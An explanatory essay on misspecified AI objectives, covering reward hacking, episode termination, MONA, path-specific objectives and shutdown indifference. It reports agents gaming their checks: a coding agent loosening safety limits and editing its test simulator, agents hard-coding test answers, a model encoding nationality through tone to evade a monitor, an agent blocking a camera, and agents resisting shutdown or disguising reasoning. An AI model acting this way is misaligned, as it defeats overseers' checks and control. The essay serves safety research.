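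The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models generalise, so Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that are equally good. They argue that p would stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups but much less so for broad ones. "The grid stays up and nobody touches the safety settings" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could achieve at least one of them in almost any environment. If designers can teach an agent categories that broad, p is close to 1 and the multiplier almost disappears. The theorem's strong case against listing good outcomes one by one is therefore weaker when applied to teaching general concepts.

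Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers could patch both loopholes once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible loopholes to find in advance.

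They also prove that limiting the agent's capability can preserve value. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the limited agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance from an uninformed policy)

where λ sets the optimisation pressure. However little information the designers can convey, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the result beats V₀, as long as some uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof uses a proxy that is a very noisy copy of the true preferences, and shows that leaning slightly towards it helps on average. It doesn't tell developers how large the benefit is or how much pressure is too much. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways by stopping training early or by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The cost is that a limited system may also miss the best solutions.

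### Do real systems fit these models?

Both models assume that the objective stays fixed and that the optimiser maximises it fully. Developers usually revise objectives during testing, and Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been harmless and fixable. They add that many systems stop learning before deployment, so they aren't explicitly maximising anything when people use them. It is an open question whether such systems still behave as if they were maximising something.

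Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes general-purpose agents, whereas engineers build and test systems for specific tasks. That objection has weakened since 2020. Coding agents now run programs and edit the tests that check their work, and Marklund and colleagues cite reports of agents doing this to improve their benchmark results.

The assumption that counted and uncounted goods compete for resources is more doubtful. A recommender that makes its users miserable may lose them and their advertising revenue, in which case an objective that counts only revenue will protect well-being up to a point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint rules this out, because increasing any attribute always uses more of the limited resource. The first NeurIPS reviewer thought the proofs relied heavily on assumptions of this kind.

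The theorems therefore don't show that any particular deployed system will cause a disaster. The ten-unit split and the shortcut plans need far weaker assumptions, and both can do harm without unlimited optimisation. In both, the harm depends on how much of the uncounted good can be lost and whether losing it raises the score.

### Adding the missing effects

The obvious repair is to put the missing effects into the objective. Economists call effects on outsiders externalities, and a cigarette tax that matches the external cost of smoking is one way to make people take them into account. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, apply this to optimisers. If f(x) is the cost that the optimiser already minimises, they would have it minimise

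f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x)

where E⁻ and E⁺ are the harms and benefits to others, and γ and δ are their weights. Their example is a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue, and loses the conversations that helped its staff work together. The lost conversations belong in E⁻.

van de Poll (2026), in *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations*, works out a similar correction for decisions inside a company. Suppose each unit of effort on practice A brings a department 3 but costs other departments 2, while each unit on practice B brings it 1.5 and gives the others 1. A department that counts only its own gains puts all ten units of effort into A, for a true total of 10. If the company charges it 2 for each unit of A and pays it 1 for each unit of B, it switches to B, and the total rises to 25.

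The correction doesn't have to be exact. If the optimiser in the ten-unit example gives the second good half its proper weight, it chooses 8–2, which is worth 4.24. That recovers more than four-fifths of the loss from ignoring the second good. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes the same point about a tax on automation, in a model where each firm ignores most of the demand that other firms lose when it replaces workers. The loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social costs, so a tax that closes half the gap removes three-quarters of the loss.

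*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) tests a payment of this kind on a simulated learning agent whose objective rewards reaching a goal quickly and omits the pollution it causes. Without the payment, the agent nearly always takes the fast, dirty action. A simple subsidy for cleaner behaviour reduces pollution and raises total welfare.

This is a good case for adding any important effect that designers already know about, even with a rough weight. It doesn't show that they can find all the effects that matter, because in each of these models the modeller already knows what is missing. Nokhiz and colleagues' position paper assumes its weights. Van de Poll's numbers are invented, and the charge works only if people can trace each effect to its cause and agree on its value. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) would require developers to state in advance what time horizon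 an objective covers, whose interests it includes and which losses would be irreversible. That might help them notice an omission, but Chang leaves testing to later work.

Adding one effect to the objective still lets the optimiser sacrifice those left out. If the recommender's designers add diversity, the final total rises from 14.1 to 17.3, but community well-being still ends at zero. This is a clear improvement as long as well-being can't fall any further. If it can keep falling, and each fall frees resources for the other three attributes, the theorem still applies and the loss is again unlimited. For requirements such as minimum safety, van de Poll uses a fixed constraint instead of a weight, so that gains elsewhere can't offset a breach.

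A constraint or an added term also needs a measurement, which the optimiser may be able to influence. The energy company's objective already included the risk of failure, measured by the simulated tests, and the agent passed those tests by changing the simulator.

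## Time limits, discounting and what happens after the end

An objective can leave out an effect because of when it happens. In the Dutch model where every smoker quits at once, an analyst who stopped counting after ten years would have seen only savings and missed the later costs.

Besides the horizon and the discount factor γ, the designers of a learning agent choose a value V for everything that happens after an episode ends. Over an episode of n steps, the agent maximises

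r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

If an action causes damage at step 300 but the episode ends at step 50, the damage counts only if the designers included it in the terminal value V, which is usually zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common convention of treating the end as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward at every later step.

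### An agent that chooses the pit

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes. A goal worth 10 points is 15 steps away, and a pit that ends the episode is one step away. Without discounting, reaching the goal scores 10 − 15 = −5 and falling into the pit scores −1, so the agent's best policy is to fall in. If the goal were 11 steps away, the two options would tie, and reaching the goal would score higher only if it were closer.

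The designers presumably penalized each step to make the agent finish the task quickly. But the agent can also reduce the total penalty by ending the episode early without finishing the task. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the result, as the table shows for a time limit of 200 steps.

| Added to every reward | Walk to the goal | Fall into the pit | Wander until the time limit | Best option |
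|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −1 | −200 | Pit |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −100 | Goal |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 200 | Wandering |

Adding a constant c to the reward at each step raises the score for the 15-step walk to the goal by 15c, but the score for the one-step fall into the pit by only c. The walk scores higher once 14c exceeds the original gap of 4 points, at a c of about 0.29. If c is above about 1.05, the agent scores highest by never finishing.

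If the agent went on collecting the constant after the episode ended, every option would gain 200c and the pit would still score 4 points more than the goal. The constant matters only because it is added to every other reward while V stays at zero. A more direct fix is to give the pit its own V. If a robot at the bottom of a pit is broken and the designers would lose more than 4 points' worth of use from it, setting the pit's V to minus that loss makes the goal the best option without changing any other reward.

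The Czech tobacco balance likewise counted a living pensioner as a cost and a dead one as zero. Valuing each year of life works like the constant in the table, because it adds something for every year lived and nothing afterwards. But that value is a real effect that the budget leaves out, whereas a designer may choose the agent's constant only because it produces the right behaviour.

### Death in idealised agents

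*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved a version of this result for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that considers every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI can't be built.

The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the chance of death is 3%. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though its objective doesn't specify that reward.

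Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the sign of its rewards. Suppose an agent knows its environment and always has some action whose value isn't zero. If no reward is below zero, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A life averaging 0.6 points a step is better than death at zero, but subtracting 1 from each step's reward lowers the average to −0.4, which is worse than death. Such a shift makes no difference in standard reinforcement learning, but it matters here because the reward for death stays at zero.

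Another problem is that an agent learning about its environment cannot learn from its own death. Suppose an agent initially gives equal odds to a safe world and to one with a 10% chance of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world only an 11% chance, even if it is in that world. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it takes falls towards zero. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

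They suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would prefer to stop existing and would shut itself down once it was able to, before it became dangerous to people. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk and that designing a safe way for it to stop would be a serious problem. The objective counts nothing after the agent's death, so it gives the agent no reason to choose a way of stopping that doesn't harm other people.

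### Agents that ended the episode early

The wolves in a Chinese computer game closely resemble the agent at the pit. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a translation of Chinese coverage, researchers trained the wolves to catch sheep and took points away as time passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at it. A wolf lost fewer points by running into a boulder than by chasing a sheep and failing to catch it. Chinese internet users saw their own burnout in the wolves.

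*How AI Agents Cheat*, a blog post about a public list of such cases, includes an agent that killed itself at the end of a game's first level to avoid losing in the second. When only losing ends the game, an agent can instead keep it from ending. Kotaku describes a program that paused Tetris just before the final piece would have filled the screen, and so never lost.

Controlled experiments show the same pattern as these anecdotes, in both directions. In adversarial imitation learning, one model learns to tell an expert's behaviour from an agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaving like the expert. Designers can make this reward always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared the two in several small simulated worlds. With positive rewards, the agents failed to learn the task in every world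 and always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a world with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes and fewer successes than a reward that could take either sign.

A bias like this can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, reports that many implementations of imitation learning wrongly assign a value of zero to terminal states. It includes two tiny worlds in which an agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one world and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the second world and badly in the first, so a researcher who tested it only in the second would think it had learned the task.

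Designers sometimes deliberately assign zero reward to the time after an episode ends. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to perform physical skills. It ends the episode when a character falls and gives the character zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling as long as characters earn positive rewards while upright.

### Adding hints without changing the best policy

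An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may take a long time to find it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can create loopholes. If an agent earns a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by going back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a "potential". A potential Φ attaches a number to each state, such as how close it is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

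γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so that the agent pays back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in. The discounted sum of these extras over n steps is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because all the terms in between cancel. The potential of the starting state, s₀, is the same whatever the agent does. Only the potential of the final state, sₙ, can affect the ranking of policies. With discounting, that term shrinks to nothing in a task that never ends. In a task that does end, designers can remove it by setting Φ to zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the rule is necessary because shaping takes back each bonus at the following step, and after the last step there isn't one.

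Suppose the designers of the agent at the pit use minus the distance to the goal as their potential, without discounting. The potential is −15 at the start and 0 at the goal, so walking to the goal earns 15 extra points and now scores 10. If the pit's potential is also zero, as the rule requires, falling in earns the same 15 extra points and scores 14, which is still 4 more than walking. If the designers break the rule and leave the pit at −15 because it is as far from the goal as the start is, falling in earns nothing extra and scores −1, so the agent walks to the goal.

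Breaking the rule happened to help because the original objective was wrong. With a sound objective, breaking it could make a bad policy the best one. Shaping that follows the rule can help an agent learn faster, but it can't repair an objective whose best policy is to jump into a pit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that their condition is necessary. Unless designers know more about the environment, they cannot be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. The exception is a positive linear transformation, such as doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them. As the pit example shows, adding a constant is safe only if it is also added after the episode ends or if every episode lasts equally long.

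Designers don't always set the potential to zero at terminal states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that training usually takes place in short episodes, which can stop in a state with any potential. Its method doesn't reset those potentials to zero, giving up the guarantee in order to learn faster. A newer difficulty arises when systems learn the potential from data. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learning doesn't ensure a terminal potential of zero, so designers have to impose it.

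### When the time limit isn't part of the task

A time limit can be part of the task, as in a football match, or just a convenience in training, where frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues show that confusing the two leads to bad policies.

If the task really ends at the time limit, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of their examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, and every later step in the trap loses 1. The best policy is to wait until the last moment and then jump, because the task ends before the penalties start. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than keep waiting.

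In another experiment, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. When its inputs included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

That is a good way to win a race, but not to keep moving indefinitely. If a robot earns 1 point a step with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth 100 points. When training stops the robot in mid-hop and treats this as a real ending, the algorithm learns that the last step was worth 1 point. When training continues past the same position, it learns that the step was worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 points. Its estimate becomes a misleading average of the two.

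The solution is to set V to zero only when something in the task itself, such as a fall, ends the episode. When time runs out, V should be the agent's current estimate of the reward it could still earn from there. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. With this change, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours, despite training in episodes of only 200 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, particularly for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit, and noted that researchers often overlook how time limits are handled or fail to report it.

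The method depends on the robot's estimate of V, which may be wrong if the robot has never seen the states that come after the time limit. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting training episodes from a wide range of random states.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

A short horizon usually makes an agent careless about later harm, but it also removes the incentive to prepare an exploit whose reward comes later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a short horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. People may not notice such a strategy, because each step can look harmless by itself.

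MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent acts, and an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not wait to see how things turn out. Training then favours the action a in state s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards never influence the training of earlier actions, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

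At γ = 0, the agent at the pit no longer prefers the pit, because every move gives a reward of −1. Approval from an overseer who wants it to reach the goal would break the tie. Potential-based shaping couldn't break it, because at γ = 0 the extra reward is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The proof also covers only the incentives that training creates, and a model may have learned bad behavior elsewhere.

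### How MONA performed

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, giving it the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning in each.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for making them thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 1 point on the easy tests or 0.7 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training would favour the easy tests, by 2 points to 1.7, while MONA would favour neither. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and poor code. The model trained with MONA earned less of the reward measured in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

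In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

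In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information, so the monitor wasn't the cause. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, the agent can delay the end of the episode. It moves on a small grid and earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data from one version of this experiment, an agent with ordinary training did this in 91.5% of runs. An agent trained with MONA never did this, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9%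 of runs.

Those results depend on approval that isn't based on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval in the loan task on what happened when a frozen copy of a model finished the job. The agent again learned to hide signals of nationality in its summaries, because their tone affected the frozen model's decisions. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real result and rewards the agent accordingly is doing ordinary training.

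### What a short horizon costs

MONA gives up some good strategies along with the bad ones. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

Designers can allow a longer horizon by letting the agent optimise its rewards over the next few steps and adding approval for what comes after. In the Camera Dropbox experiment, the longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, but when it was too long, the agent went back to reward hacking by blocking the camera. Even with noisy approval, the agent performed well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera.

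MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be difficult with very capable systems.

Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in Camera Dropbox with one learned from examples, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. The best version of the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely does anything useful has little chance to cheat. Heath also trained the agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or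 bring back the hacking.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice may now be out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, cites several sources reporting that exploits have become more complex and involve more steps. It also reports that agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, an exploit that can take just one step and that MONA would not prevent.

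## Objectives that ignore effects along chosen causal paths

MONA removes the incentive for multi-step exploits by ignoring all later rewards, including rewards from good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. A path-specific objective still counts later effects, except those that reach the score through something the agent shouldn't use as a means, such as a user's political opinions.

The sum V(a) had one switch for each effect. Here each causal path has its own switch, so the same effect can count when it arises in one way but not in another. A click might count if a post matched the user's interests, but not if earlier posts had changed those interests to make the user easier to predict.

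### Finding what an agent has an incentive to control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. A diagram consists of variables joined by arrows that stand for direct causal influence. Some variables are the agent's decisions, some are the utilities it maximises, and the rest describe the world. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

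One of their examples is a recommender that earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts affects clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can change its utility by influencing X. More precisely, let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made decision d. Suppose X took this value while everything else responded to the agent's actual, optimal decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy the agent could follow, there is some d for which expected utility would differ.

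In the diagram, a control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the agent can't change them, so it has no control incentive on them.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The strength of the incentive depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. The test also requires designers to know the causal structure, although Everitt and colleagues point out that this structure often follows from how the designers built the agent and its objective.

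Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), which criticizes this design, describes a case in which the design helps. A site offers a user five links, one at a time, and the user leaves after declining one. The user clicks on a link to a cat post half the time. The user clicks on the first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but reading that post makes the user click on every panda link that follows.

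Five cat links get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda links get 2, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the score is calculated as if the user's opinion of pandas never changes, the panda links score only 0.66 and the recommender shows cats.

### Scoring an action step by step

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turn this idea into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action could easily harm it. A reward may be hard to write because people disagree about which political opinions are better, or because the law forbids a trading system from aiming for a particular market price. It may also be hard to write if the delicate part is the reward mechanism itself, because an agent that rewrites the mechanism could also delete any penalty for doing so.

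The method has four steps:

1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S.
2. Choose a default action ā, and assume a policy for the agent's later actions.
3. Work out how Z would develop after the default action.
4. Score each possible action a as if Z developed that way, while S responded to a.

An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(S_a, Z_a), where U is its total reward and the subscripts show which action each part of the world responds to. The path-specific agent maximises the expected value of

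U(S_a, Z_ā)

with S also responding to the default version of Z. Whatever action the agent considers, Z stays the same in the calculation, so changing Z can't raise the score.

The objective must ignore indirect influence as well as direct influence, such as when a recommender gets people to visit more often and frequent visits change their opinions. The designers' estimate of Z therefore can't depend on anything that the current action changes.

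Designers can estimate Z in three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy they trust. If they can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how Z normally changes or assume Z keeps its present value. That assumption works best when Z would have changed little anyway.

### The river and the recommender

The earlier ice cream simulation uses the simplest of these defaults and freezes the person's position on the path. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but only if the person is in the river.

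The last column below subtracts 11 points for pushing, which is what the designers would do if they had thought of it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person in, takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

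In this small world, a penalty would have been easier than a path-specific objective, which is meant for cases where nobody can write the penalty. The path-specific objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river after an accident.

The second experiment used a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Several recommenders learned in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replaced the worst. This selection favoured systems that had made their users' tastes more predictable.

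Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated preferences as delicate but considered it acceptable for a recommender to influence loyalty to the platform, since it can earn loyalty by giving good service. They changed the selection score to count the clicks each system would have received if preferences had followed a default course. For that default, they tried keeping preferences fixed, assuming that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more, and simulating a recommender that chose at random.

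All three versions slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and none noticeably reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed. The random-recommender default did slightly better than the others, and no version added more than 15% to training time.

### Influence without a motive

Preferences kept drifting because users in the simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. Even a random recommender changed their preferences somewhat, and an accurate one changes them faster because it keeps showing people topics they already like. The path-specific score removed the reward for changing preferences, but good recommendations still changed them as a side effect.

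The method therefore also needs what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But if the content that most interests someone also radicalises them, a recommender can do harm just by predicting their interests well. Designers can show that a system is unstable by finding one example, but proving that it is stable is much harder.

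Armstrong and Gorman use a mobile game to illustrate a more serious problem. The game's algorithm picks opponents for new players and earns reward when they buy equipment. Two of the swords are equally good, a longsword and a much flashier, more expensive one. A player who loses to someone with the flashy sword overrates it and buys one. If designers score the algorithm as if the player's ranking of the swords hadn't changed, they predict that the player will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent the algorithm picks. The algorithm then gains nothing from choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

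This works only if nothing else carries the same influence. The match also changes what the player knows about the game, which might include "I lost to the expensive sword". If the designers freeze the player's ranking in the prediction but not this knowledge, choosing the flashy opponent can still raise the prediction. The algorithm may then make the same choice as before, which also changes the player's actual ranking.

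The creators of the diagrams agreed with the critique that removing a control incentive doesn't make a variable safe from influence. They had added "instrumental" to the term partly to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond ordinary side effects, because an agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable. Cutting one path may therefore be useless if a closely related variable remains on another.

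### Estimating what would have happened

To score a path-specific objective exactly, designers need to know how the same person would respond to two different actions at once. For the recommender, they need the user's opinions after seeing the default posts combined with the user's other behaviour after seeing the actual posts, and nobody can observe that combination.

Working out effects over a single step may be manageable, but experiments alone generally aren't enough to work out effects over several steps. Suppose a post makes a user visit more often. More visits lead to more clicks, which the designers want to count, and to changed opinions, which they want to ignore. The calculation then needs two values for the number of visits, one for each path.

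*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) states that ordinary data are enough to estimate the effect along chosen paths if researchers can estimate the total effect, there are no hidden common causes, and no path they count starts with the same arrow as one they leave out. The recommender fails the last condition because both paths start with the arrow from posts to visits.

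Sometimes an experimenter can separate the paths physically. If a website sends a user's age to two programs, the experimenter can give each program a different age and record the combined result. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out when physical operations like this can produce samples of a counterfactual. These operations can't do so if the same mechanism would have to respond twice for the same person. No trial can measure, for example, the share of people who would have one result with a treatment and the opposite result without it (*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, 2026). Researchers can still set a value by assumption, for instance that the treatment harms nobody.

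A computer simulation avoids this problem because it can run the same simulated person twice, but the result is only as good as the simulation. A wrong estimate still removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but the agent then optimises for a world that would never have existed. According to the comment with the panda example, separating a user's original opinions from the effects of earlier posts might require a site to train its model on just one post per user, which would leave it with much less data.

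### Earlier methods that make the same cut

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier proposals are special cases of their method, including the first four below. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add the fifth.

| Method | What the agent should not use as a means | What the score uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences recorded at the start |
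| Current reward function | Its own reward function | Today's version, applied to future events |
| Counterfactual reward function | Its own reward function | The version a default policy would have led to |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces feedback | Feedback on a separately chosen action |
| Causal indifference | The instruction to shut down | Both possible instructions, with fixed weights |

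Fixing the reward function in advance prevents an agent from gaining by rewriting it. If today's function, which rewards clean floors, is used to score the agent's plans, a plan to replace "clean the floor" with "do nothing" scores badly.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action and the system asks the overseer about another, drawn separately from the same policy. If the action taken corrupts the feedback, the inflated rating goes to the other action, so the action that caused the tampering gets no credit for it. This method doesn't require designers to freeze anything.

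Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's in which the default is also the agent's own expected behaviour. An action drawn from that behaviour determines the state of the channel, such as whether someone presses a button. The action under consideration affects everything else. The solution is behaviour that is best when the agent assumes that the channel responds to that same behaviour.

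A comment on Taylor's post shows that such an agent may also ignore useful warnings. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 points if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 points if it isn't. An agent that made paperclips on heads and staples on tails would average 2.5 points. But in the scored world the button has a 50% chance of being pressed whichever result the agent saw, so a paperclip is worth 1.5 points and a staple 1. The agent therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5 points. Similarly, an agent might ignore clear signs that its operators were about to shut it down, and keep doing whatever had alarmed them.

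### Indifference to shutdown

An agent that earns reward by working usually loses reward when someone turns it off, so it has an incentive to prevent shutdown. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes methods that let rewards depend on an event without motivating the agent to make the event more or less likely.

Utility indifference uses compensation to make an agent ignore its influence on whether it is told to shut down. If the agent expects 10 points for continuing to work and 2 for shutting down, it receives 8 extra points when told to shut down, so it has no reason to encourage or prevent the instruction. However, it also plans as if the instruction will never come. If maintaining its off switch lowers its score by 1 point, the agent lets the switch break, because a working switch adds nothing to its score.

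Causal indifference instead adds together two scores for each plan, one assuming that the instruction comes and one assuming that it doesn't:

E[normal reward | no instruction] + E[shutdown reward | instruction]

The designers impose both cases, so the agent can't change their weights. Suppose the agent loses 5 points if it fails to shut down when told. Maintaining the switch scores 9 + 0 = 9 and neglecting it scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent maintains it. For the same reason, causal indifference discourages an agent from building other agents that won't shut down.

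Carey and Everitt show that this doesn't ensure human control. People also need to know when to give the instruction, and an agent that is indifferent to the instruction has no incentive to inform them. For example, an indifferent chatbot rewarded for long conversations would have no incentive to stop users from turning it off, or to tell them that it was wasting their time. Carey and Everitt add that an agent should be safe to turn off at any moment, because it could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

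### Work since 2025

MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues analysed with the same diagrams, cuts every path from an action to later rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) cuts a much narrower path. Its method lets an agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, and scores each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it does. A small bonus for accepting then makes the agent prefer to accept.

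Suppose an agent can either walk straight to a target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first detour to a button that disables such requests. The numbers below are illustrative, with a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Original score | Hudson's score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
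| Disable requests, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

If designers kept the original score and banned the agent from refusing shutdown, it would disable the shutdown requests. Under Hudson's score, the agent walks straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked.

Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the change does not reduce performance before the first update request. In small simulated worlds, the agents accepted shutdown as intended. Using prompts to apply the idea to language models also greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. However, the method has to make refusal easy, and it relies on the bonus to stop the agent from refusing. It also depends on the original goal to ensure that the agent keeps people informed and that shutdown does no harm.

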